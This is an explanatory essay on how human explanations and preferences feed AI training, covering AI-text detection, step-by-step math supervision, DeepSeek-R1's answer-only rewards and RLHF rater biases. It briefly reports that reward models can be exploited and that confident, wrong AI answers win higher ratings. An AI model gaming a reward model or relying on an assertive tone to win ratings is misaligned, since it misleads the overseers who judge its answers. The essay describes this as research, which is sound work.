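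Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, used some of the experts' explanations to train a detector that marks suspicious passages and explains why. They added 316 examples based on the explanations to about 2,000 that another model had generated. The detector then rated a random machine-written text as more suspicious than a random human-written one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Further training, which rewarded correct verdicts on texts of known origin, raised this to 93%. Most of the detector's accuracy came from this second stage, but the experiment was not a full test of what the explanations could teach, because Creo and Ranganath meant the explained examples mainly to teach the format.

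Newer models no longer need the experts' guidebook to spot machine-written text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave 72 models a simple prompt that asked for evidence, reasons and a verdict. On 860 documents, including human texts that a model had edited, accuracy at identifying who had written the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. In a larger test, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. The models' explanations mentioned many of the signs that earlier research had found, such as hedged claims and morals spelled out for the reader. Asking for explanations also improved some verdicts, whereas it had made GPT-4o's worse.

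### Checking the cues against the facts

Amazon customers now accuse writers of selling machine-written books. *"Is This Book AI-Generated?"* (2026) leaves open whether these customers are recognising machine writing or mistaking human writing for it. Reading their reasons, however detailed, cannot settle this.

Anyone who wants to learn from people's reasons should first measure how accurately those people judge texts of known origin. The test has to be long enough to rule out luck. A person who guesses will get at least 4 out of 5 right about 19% of the time and at least 13 out of 20 right about 13% of the time, but will almost never get 54 out of 60. The jam experiment suggested that it is safer to collect the verdicts before asking for reasons.

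The next step is to count how often each named cue appears in both classes, using texts that the judges have not seen. One of Russell's experts noticed that machine-written articles kept quoting people called Emily or Sarah. At least one of these names appeared in 19 of the 30 GPT-4o articles and 21 of the 30 by Claude. These counts mean little without the number of human articles that contain the names. Suppose that 2 of the 30 human articles in each batch do. The model o1-Pro preferred the names of real people, so suppose that only 1 of its 30 articles contains either name. A rule that calls an article machine-written if it mentions an Emily or a Sarah would then do as follows:

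| Model | Machine-written articles caught | Human articles correctly passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 47 of 60 (78%) |
| Claude | 21 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 49 of 60 (82%) |
| o1-Pro | 1 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 29 of 60 (48%) |

The cue would pass a test on new articles by Claude but fail on articles by o1-Pro. A researcher who had tested only the first two models might have added it to a guidebook just as it stopped being useful. If 19 of the 30 human articles had also contained one of the names, the cue would have been useless from the start, even though the expert had described the machine-written articles correctly.

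Judges may be able to tell two kinds of text apart even when researchers find no cue that separates them. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot, after warning about half of them that a detector would scan their work. Judges then saw pairs of pieces, one from each group, and had to pick the human-written one. They chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time, although none of the features Tabach measured differed between the groups. The judges may have noticed something else, but with so few writers, one or two distinctive styles could also explain the result.

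A cue can also separate the classes without being the reason for a particular verdict. One way to check is to change the cue, for instance by renaming Emily, and see whether the verdict changes. Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text was older than language models in 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts. In a similar test, Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026. This altered at most four of the model's verdicts on who had written the prose, no more than running the same prompt twice did, so the dates had rarely been decisive. Another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, changed 30 of its verdicts on who had supplied the ideas.

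## Writing out the steps of a mathematics solution

A reader can check a written mathematics solution without knowing how its author thought, which makes mathematics the most favourable case for human explanations. Suppose Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. Someone might write that four times two dozen is eight dozen, that eight dozen is 96, and that 96 divided by 16 is 6. Anyone who can multiply and divide can confirm each step. Readers could likewise find the mistake in Newton's account of the dice because they could check its claims for themselves.

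The author may have seen at once that eight dozen among 16 people is half a dozen each, then written the longer calculation because it looks more like a proper solution. In that case her solution would still be valid, because each step follows from what came before, but it would not show how she found the answer. A shopper's reason with the same fault would be worthless as evidence about her choice, but the fault does no harm to a child learning division from the solution.

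### Solutions for a model to copy

The cookie problem comes from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The people who wrote the problems also wrote the solutions, and were told to explain their work as much as possible, in their own style. By comparing different workers' answers, the researchers estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contained serious errors.

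These written steps helped models far more than the explanations of sentence pairs did. A model with six billion parameters solved 20.6% of new problems after training on the full solutions, but 5.2% after training to give only the final answer. One likely reason is that each step produces something the next step needs. A model that has written "96 cookies" only has to divide by 16. Explanations of sentence pairs, such as why a man leaning over a truck is touching it, rarely contain a result that the label depends on.

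Cobbe and colleagues also trained a second model, a verifier, to pick the best of 100 attempted solutions. It learned from attempts that a program had marked right or wrong by their final answers alone. This marking takes little effort, but it accepts bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a student must choose a programme of four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. A model correctly counted three programmes that contain both algebra and geometry. It then counted three with algebra "and another math course", which can only be geometry, and three with geometry and another mathematics course, so it counted the same three programmes three times. Its total of nine is still correct, because three programmes include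 algebra but not geometry and three include geometry but not algebra.

### Asking whether each step is right

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had labellers check a model's solutions to competition problems line by line. The labellers marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable and made progress, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. In one problem, a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, x. If a solution correctly reaches 5x = 6x − 14 and then concludes that x = 7, the labeller marks that last step negative. For most solutions, the task ended at the first negative step. The researchers trained their model on about 800,000 labels covering 75,000 solutions.

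"Is this step right?" is a proxy question that people can answer without reporting anything about their own minds. The labeller only has to compare one line of the solution with the lines above it. She did not write the solution, so she has no choice of her own to reconstruct, and she doesn't have to write a sentence or decide how much background to leave out.

Researchers can also check her answers easily, by deciding in advance which steps are wrong and seeing whether she finds them. Lightman and colleagues gave each labeller 30 test problems before most of the work began, and admitted only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. They mixed further tests into the work and removed labellers whose accuracy fell too far. Nobody could write a similar answer key for why a particular shopper chose a pair of stockings. Labellers still have to use some judgement, because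 two people can agree that a step is correct and disagree about whether it makes progress.

The labels trained a judge that estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies the probabilities together. A solution with four steps at 0.95 scores 0.81. One with steps at 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.40 scores 0.38, because a single doubtful step is enough to spoil a solution. The researchers compared this judge with one that had learned only from final answers. Each had to choose one of 100 solutions to questions from recent exams, which the models could not have seen in training:

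| Exam | Questions | Most common answer | Judge trained on final answers | Judge trained on steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics) | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The two judges were trained on different solutions. The judge of final answers learned from over ten times as many, while the labellers had mostly seen wrong solutions chosen because they looked convincing. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison in which every judge learned from the same solutions, and their best step judge supplied the labels in place of humans. Training on step labels still gave better results. The researchers attribute this to step labels showing where a mistake is, whereas a wrong final answer shows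 only that there is one.

Jonathan Uesato and colleagues had earlier compared the two methods on school problems and found that they led to similar accuracy. Lightman and colleagues think this was because the earlier study used far fewer step labels. Cost is the main obstacle to collecting more. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes human step labels as reliable but expensive, and tries to do without them. It rewards a model only for correct verdicts on whole solutions, which also makes the model better at checking individual steps.

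### Rewarding only the final answer

The Chinese company DeepSeek went further and trained a model to solve problems without showing it worked solutions at this stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published in *Nature* that September, describes how the researchers started with a model that had learned only to predict text. They told it to write out its reasoning and then an answer, which a program checked. As Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains, an attempt earned 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was not. The model also earned a reward for using the required format, but the content of its reasoning did not affect the reward.

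The model made 16 attempts at each question, and the training program compared each attempt's reward with the others:

Advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose all 16 attempts use the right format and four are correct. The average reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The program then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, along with whatever steps each contains. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage rises to 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect.

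The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition whose answers are whole numbers. Its solutions grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

DeepSeek's researchers had skipped human examples on purpose. They argued that the quality of human examples can limit a model trained to copy them, and that such a model may never find better methods that people do not use. They also pointed out that written solutions often omit checking and reflection. The cookie solution, for example, contains no sign that its author doubted a step. Someone who learned only from such solutions might never learn what to do after a mistake.

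The experiment shows that a model can become good at these problems without being trained to copy worked solutions at this stage. It is weaker evidence that copying them would have held the model back. The starting model had also already been trained on many explanations, since its data included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers therefore began with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style that people could follow. Later they added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. The scores changed as follows:

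| Test | R1-Zero | After the readable examples | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |

The researchers blamed the early drop in mathematics scores on the small number of examples. Further training made up for the drop on the American exam but not on the Chinese one. R1 went through several other stages, so the table cannot show how much of the remaining difference came from making the reasoning readable.

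### Right answers with invalid steps

Training a model this way does not directly reward valid steps, and even training on valid steps does not guarantee them. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, studied artificial word problems for which a program can check every step. They trained a small model only on valid solutions with up to 15 operations. On problems of the lengths used in training, its answers and steps were nearly always both right. On the hardest problems, which needed 23 operations, it got 58.0% of the answers right, but 31.6% of those right answers had invalid steps.

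More than half of the invalid solutions contained no arithmetic mistake. The program looks for errors such as a step that needs the number of salivary glands, which is 21, but uses the number of manatees in a marsh, which is also 21. The sum is still right, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would miss the mistake.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged solutions. A model trained on solutions with a small share of their words shuffled got 60.1% of the hardest problems right, slightly more than the model trained on clean ones, but none of its solutions passed the check. Another model, trained on steps from unrelated problems, still got 82% of problems of familiar length right, mostly the short ones, but on longer problems it did no better than always answering zero. Written steps can therefore help a model without being a valid argument for its answer. The researchers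 did not test whether the steps matched the computation inside the model, so even the valid solutions may not show how the model reached its answers.

### When added reasons lower accuracy

The large benefit of written steps in mathematics does not extend to every task. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained the model LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, with and without rationales. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that ended in the correct answer. Each task had 20,000 training examples.

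Accuracy rose by more than 40 percentage points on all four mathematics tasks, including 50.9 points on GSM8K, but fell on 11 of the 18 tasks. It fell by 9.2 points on deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. That drop shrank to 4.7 points after the researchers searched for better training settings.

They also measured reliability, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The model answered each question ten times, so an answer that came up eight times had a confidence of 80%, and such answers should be right 80% of the time. Training with rationales improved this match on 12 tasks compared with training on labels alone. On GSM8K, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 58 points to 4. The match tended to worsen on the tasks where accuracy fell most, including the Quora questions.

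When Zhu and colleagues replaced the rationales with blanks of the same length on three tasks, accuracy returned to about the level of training on labels alone, so the extra text between question and answer was not the problem. They then read 100 cases that the model got wrong with rationales and right without them. The reasoning was illogical in 57, missed the point in 18, and mostly repeated the question in 23. In one example, the task was to name the topic of a question about what position Willie Davis played in baseball. The model's rationale was that a position is a thing, and it chose "entity", but the dataset's label was "human being".

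GPT-4o rated all but one of 360 sampled rationales, 20 from each task, as helpful, so reading them would not have predicted the harm. A rationale can support the right label for its own example and still train a model to reason its way to wrong answers on new examples it would otherwise have got right. People didn't write these rationales, so poor self-knowledge can't explain the falls in accuracy. The study doesn't show whether human rationales would have done better, but training on human explanations of sentence pairs and everyday questions had already shown little benefit. Zhu and colleagues found that rationales helped most on difficult tasks, and sorting questions by topic may require little written reasoning.

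### Human solutions against a model's

Even in mathematics, recent comparisons mostly favour solutions written by models. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, asked former competitors to solve 50 hard problems and document their thinking in great detail. The volunteers then revised the solutions three times. The researchers trained a model, Qwen2.5-32B, on these solutions or on ones by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that writes long chains of reasoning. They tested it on 256 competition problems:

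| Fifty training solutions | Correct on a single attempt |
|---|---|
| Human, first version | 5.5% |
| Human, fourth version | 4.5% |
| Human, fourth version, edited by a model | 7.8% or 10.0%, depending on the instructions |
| QwQ, correct answers | 19.3% |
| QwQ, wrong answers | 21.2% |

Without any training, Qwen2.5-32B got 5.4% right when its prompt contained 20 of QwQ's solutions, so the human solutions had taught it nothing measurable.

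While revising, Du and colleagues noticed that people usually write up a solution after solving the problem, and often state a conclusion before the steps that support it, so readers can't see how they found it. For the fourth version, the team arranged the steps in the order someone might have discovered them. This was still a reconstruction, and it didn't help. The team suspected that the volunteers' different styles made the solutions hard to learn from, especially since there were only 50 solutions.

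A recording made during the attempt would be more accurate. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) collected 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud as they worked on problems that needed no specialist knowledge. Only 507 ended in a correct answer. An accurate record of an attempt often shows the person failing, which is one reason people tidy their solutions before showing them to anyone.

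Chandra and colleagues tested whether the wording of human solutions was part of the trouble. They trained small models on human solutions, on a larger model's solutions, and on human solutions that the larger model had paraphrased without adding detail. These are the highest accuracies reached during training:

| Model and test | Human | Human, paraphrased | Model, right answers | Model, wrong answers |
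|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29% | not tested | 38% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39% | not tested | 58% | 59% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 17% | 20% | 23% | 19% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH | 30% | 37% | 34% | 32% |

Paraphrasing raised accuracy in both tests, and the larger Gemma model learned best from paraphrased human solutions. The mathematics in the human solutions was evidently sound, but a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. *Hint Tuning* (2026) fits this explanation, since its models learned more from their own solutions than from those of the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

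Correctness still matters, despite the success of wrong answers. Many of the wrong solutions contained mostly good steps and a small slip. When Chandra and colleagues instead used solutions full of invented formulas, the smaller Gemma model's accuracy on MATH fell to 8%, about half of what it reached with human solutions.

Human solutions still have an advantage on problems that a model cannot solve. If all 16 of its attempts fail, they earn the same reward for correctness, so training has no successful attempt to reinforce. In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) collected human solutions to 417 competition problems that a model had failed 32 times each. They also used 669 olympiad proofs from the website of Evan Chen, a coach of the American team.

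Copying the solutions directly made models worse, because experts leave out steps that a human reader can fill in. One geometry solution relied on an angle being acute without proving it. Mendes and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite each solution in full, in its own style, using the expert's version as a guide. But a model that has been shown the next result may use unjustified algebra to reach it, much as a labeller can invent reasoning that leads to a label she has been given. To counter this, the researchers trained the model to write less like a copy of itself that was given only the expert's intermediate results and was therefore prone to such jumps.

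With fewer than 1,000 human solutions, the method raised the chance of at least one correct attempt in 128 by up to 31%. Rewarding checked answers on the 417 hard problems had lowered the model's success over repeated attempts.

### Tasks with no answer to check

The olympiad proofs show that human steps can be useful even when there is no final number to compare. But whether a proof is correct still doesn't depend on whether readers like it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that tasks such as writing have no dependable automatic check, and that a model used to assign rewards can be exploited. For these tasks, DeepSeek's researchers went back to examples made with human annotators and kept the reward-based training short.

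Checking each step may carry over to other subjects better than checking answers, since a person can often tell whether one sentence of an argument follows from another without knowing the right conclusion. Lightman and colleagues tested it only on mathematics and science exams, and said nobody yet knew how far the gains would extend.

Many judgements do not consist of steps that lead to a conclusion. Two readers of the review of Ruiz's film can agree that it says the plot creaks, the jokes are sharp and the ending is perfect, and still disagree about whether it is positive overall. A checker could catch a misquotation of the review, but could not mark either reader's weighing of the reasons wrong in the way it could mark x = 7 wrong.

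## Saying which of two AI answers is better, and why

When a chatbot writes a story or helps someone word a difficult letter, no program can check the result the way it can check a numerical answer. Developers therefore often show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, and then use the reward model to train the chatbot. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

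### From choices to a trained chatbot

The reward model gives every answer a score, r. In the standard version, the difference between two scores determines the probability that a person chooses answer A over answer B:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This has the same form as the formula for choosing between two homes, but a neural network calculates each answer's score from its text instead of adding up weighted attributes. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that someone chooses A is 73%. When someone does choose A, training raises A's score relative to B's, with the largest adjustment when A's predicted chance was very low.

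The chatbot's training then works much like DeepSeek's training on mathematics, except that the reward depends on a prediction of what people like instead of on whether the answer is correct.

A choice between two answers doesn't show why someone preferred one. Suppose Maya and Tom both compare two answers about removing a wasps' nest, and both prefer the long one with a safety warning to the short one without. Maya wanted the warning but found the answer too long, while Tom liked the detail but found the warning patronising. The dataset contains two identical votes, yet if the next pair offers a short answer with a warning and a long one without, they will disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that some tasks may have no single correct preference, because one user wants detail that another finds verbose.

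Some raters may have no settled preference, so they could write a sensible reason for their choice and still choose differently the next day. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

### Confident answers seem more accurate

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) investigated what affects people's ratings. Online workers checked 900 texts, most of them by language models, for ten kinds of error. Other workers gave the same texts an overall rating from 1 to 5, based on whatever they thought important. The researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual mistakes had a much smaller effect.

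The raters may have cared little about facts, or they may not have noticed the mistakes. A second experiment gives good reason to suspect that they didn't notice. The researchers had five models write 1,500 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They varied the style with instructions that the raters never saw. For some texts, they told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and for others, to sound cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic. They also asked for short, simple words in some texts and long, technical ones in others.

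These instructions might also have changed how many mistakes the models made, so the researchers checked 300 of the texts themselves. The table leaves out texts in which the model refused to answer:

| Style | Workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
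| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found errors in twice as many confident texts as cautious ones, but the workers found them in less than a third as many. In every style the workers reported fewer errors than the researchers did, although they had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Complexity made little difference to the number of errors the workers reported.

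The percentages are rough because the researchers checked only about 60 texts in each style, and they acknowledged that their own ratings weren't strictly unbiased. Cautious texts also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. That may explain why they contained fewer errors, but not why the workers thought they contained the most errors.

More assertive texts also received higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Part of this correlation could arise because better answers sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. They called this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

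### Why the reason would not mention the tone

Suppose a rater prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one and writes that it is "more accurate". She honestly believes this, but the tone influenced her judgment of accuracy, and she can report that influence only if she noticed it. The students who thought they disliked a cold teacher because of his accent had the same difficulty. Hosking and colleagues doubted that asking raters to justify their scores would fully reveal their biases.

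The reasons that raters give are consistent with this. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) asked people to choose between AI answers and explain their choices in writing. A language model classified 6,618 of the explanations, labelling 61.4% as discussing correctness or completeness, 5.9% as discussing stylistic qualities such as friendliness, and only 0.3% as discussing how authoritative an answer was. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that their guidelines had kept people focused on substance. They may be right, but people who had been swayed by a confident tone without noticing would have written the same things. Only an experiment that changes the tone, like the earlier one, can separate the two possibilities.

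People will also write reasons for an answer they rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the swapped-photograph experiment to AI answers. Fifty people chose between two answers, and on 200 trials the next page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. They objected to only 9% of the swaps. One person picked an answer linking Lucifer's name to the planet Venus, then saw one that called Lucifer a planet, and praised the swapped answer for its "specific and accurate information".

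As with the photographs, some people noticed the swaps without objecting, including nine who described them in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of the written reasons also fitted the answer originally chosen better than the one on the page. The 91% figure therefore overstates how often people were deceived, but a company that collects only choices and reasons would not know which ones to discard.

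### Ratings, marked passages and written reasons

A narrower question can ask about the answers instead of the rater's motives. One option is to have people rate each answer on listed attributes. For HelpSteer2, people rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity on five-point scales. They also chose between the answers, said how much better the winner was, and wrote their reasons. Wang and colleagues could therefore train reward models on different kinds of feedback about the same material, starting from the same language model. They tested them on RewardBench, a set of nearly 3,000 pairs in which one answer is known to be better:

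| Human feedback used in training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Choices | 91.5 |
| Choices, with stronger preferences counting for more | 92.7 |
| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then choices weighted by strength | 93.7 |
| Choices, with the model naming the better answer | 90.0 |
| Written reasons followed by choices, in the same format | 88.1 |

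Using ratings and choices together worked best. But rating the other four attributes did not improve on rating helpfulness alone, even though the researchers had used RewardBench itself to decide how to combine the five.

The model that first learned to write the human reasons should be compared with the one that scored 90.0 in the row above, because both had to compare two answers and name the winner in words. Learning to write the reasons first lowered the overall score by 1.9 points. It raised the score from 80.0 to 82.2 on difficult conversational comparisons, but lowered it from 90.9 to 84.9 on mathematics and coding. Wang and colleagues suggested that the model could work out for itself why an answer was better more effectively than it could learn from people's explanations. They also warned that they had only about 6,600 tasks and had given people little guidance on what to write.

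In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected a larger set of 40,476 comparisons, again with reasons written by people. Their reward models learned from the choices and ratings but not from the reasons. One kind wrote its own critique of the answers before scoring them. Training rewarded it for matching people's scores and using the right format, regardless of the critique's content. Trained on all the data, it got 82.7% right on another test, RM-Bench, while an ordinary reward model got 78.5%.

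The critiques don't fully explain this result, because the critique-writing model started from a language model already trained to reason. When the researchers started from the same language model they had used for the ordinary reward model, the critique-writing model scored only 72.5%. In both cases, people supplied the verdicts and the model learned its own way of reaching them.

A rater can also mark the faulty passage. The clearest measured benefit comes from mathematics, where Lightman and colleagues found that a judge trained on marked steps did better than one trained on final answers. In 2023, Zeqiu Wu and colleagues extended passage-level feedback to RLHF, with separate scores for different criteria. A second person can easily check a marked passage because it identifies a particular claim. But a rater who believes a confident false sentence won't mark it.

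When people are asked about one attribute, other attributes can affect their answers. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a text that answered a different request. The workers rightly called it irrelevant, but they were also more likely to call it factually wrong, even though they had been told to judge the facts independently of the request. Workers who had checked for particular errors also gave overall ratings that depended more on those errors than the ratings of people who had not. A developer who wants accuracy to count for more may welcome this, but can no longer tell from the ratings what people would have cared about without being asked to check for errors.

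### Finding an influence the rater leaves out

Fitting weights to a rater's choices, as Morris and colleagues did for homes and films, can reveal an influence that she does not report. Suppose a rater compares several hundred pairs of answers. Other people have already checked the facts and scored each answer for accuracy and clarity. Asked afterwards how much each attribute mattered to her on a 100-point scale, she gives accuracy 80, clarity 40 and length 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, take only the pairs that differ in a single respect:

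| Difference between the answers | How often she chooses the answer with more | Fitted weight | Stated weight, divided by 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point of accuracy | 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One point of clarity | 62% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 words of length | 69% | 0.8 | 0 |

Each fitted weight is the natural logarithm of the odds of her choice. For length, this is ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.8. She is right that accuracy matters to her twice as much as clarity, but she has left out length, which matters more to her than clarity.

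The two sets of weights make different predictions about new pairs. Suppose one answer is a point less accurate than the other but 200 words longer, and both are equally clear. Her stated weights give the longer answer a value of −1.0 relative to the other, which predicts that she will choose it 27% of the time. The fitted weights give −1.0 + 2 × 0.8 = 0.6, which predicts 65%. Her choices on a hundred such pairs would easily show which prediction is better.

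Real answers usually differ in several ways at once, so a researcher would have to fit all the weights together. The weight for length might then reflect something nobody had scored, such as how completely an answer covers the question. The researcher can check this by padding an answer with repetition and seeing whether the rater likes it more. The accuracy scores also have to come from someone who has checked the facts. If the rater supplied them, a confident tone might raise her accuracy scores, and the fitted weight for tone could be near zero even though tone had swayed her.

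Length caused trouble in HelpSteer3 too. Under the guidelines, length should usually have had no direct effect on people's choices, though they were to slightly prefer the shorter answer in a tie. When both answers were short, the reward model trained on the English data preferred the correct one 84.6% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, this fell to 59.8%. For a reward model trained on data in other languages, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

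These preferences affected what the chatbot learned. Wang and colleagues trained the same language model separately with each reward model. On Arena Hard, a test of difficult requests, training with the English reward model raised its score from 62.4 to 87.0, while training with the multilingual one raised it to 69.8. The English reward model produced the better score even though it was more affected by length. But another language model judges the Arena Hard answers, and it may also favor long ones. In one published example, someone asks for a folk tune in written notation. The original model starts with the tune, while the model trained with the English reward model starts with a long guide to the notation.

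If a reward model gives longer answers higher scores, that does not prove that the raters preferred longer answers. Wu trained reward models after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs. With the original labels, the correlation between an answer's score and its length was 0.16. With half of the labels swapped, so that they contained no information about people's preferences, it rose to 0.39. A researcher who wants to know what influenced the raters should therefore fit weights to the raters' choices, not to the reward model's scores.

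### Experts who compare research proposals

Experts might give more useful reasons than online workers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to judge 135 research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, overall and on two of its parts, and wrote comments. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores.

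Researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only when the first researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. Those two figures come from 76 and 65 comparisons, so much of the rise could be chance. They also don't isolate the effect of the written comments. To build their benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements where the scores differed by at least two points. They estimated that other experts would agree with these 77% of the time.

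The discussions were more useful for explaining the disagreements. A language model sorted the transcripts by the cause of the disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about earlier work. Discussion can correct both. In 23% the researchers expected different outcomes from an experiment, and in 21% they differed over how much to value qualities such as novelty. Discussion may not resolve these differences, and averaging the scores would hide them.

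Baig and colleagues also asked AI models to predict the experts' preferences and justify their predictions. The best, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. For proposals that answered the same research question, many of the models' justifications focused on how well each proposal answered it, which the human experts had been told not to emphasise. This suggested a cause for some of the errors, so the researchers tested it by removing the question. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. Showing the models examples of the experts' judgements helped less consistently. Some models improved, but their justifications often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

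### Whether the reasons are worth the time

The argument against collecting reasons is that they take time and have not made reward models for text more accurate overall. In HelpSteer2, saying how much better one answer was took a single click and raised the score by 1.2 points, whereas written reasons lowered it. Discussion takes even longer. In TASTE, researchers spent 90 minutes judging each group of five research questions and another 60 discussing them.

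The argument for asking people to explain their choices is that choices alone often don't show which of two features that occur together people want, such as the warning and the length in the wasps' nest answers. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes a reward model that uses stated reasons to tell such features apart. The model learned from comparisons of action sequences, not texts. As the researchers added more comparisons, its accuracy on an unfamiliar picking task rose to 0.913, while the baseline methods soon stopped improving. More varied wording of the reasons raised accuracy from 0.820 to 0.867. The model still benefited when only a quarter or half of the comparisons came with reasons, so a developer might not have to pay for an explanation of every choice.

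That method would help Maya and Tom, who know what they liked. It could do harm when a rater credits accuracy but was responding to tone, because it would train the model to rely on her mistaken reason. For chatbot answers, the measured results so far favour spending most of the budget on choices and helpfulness ratings, and asking for reasons only on a sample that someone will read. HelpSteer3 kept the written reasons but limited them to a sentence or two, which cut their average length from 483 characters to 215.
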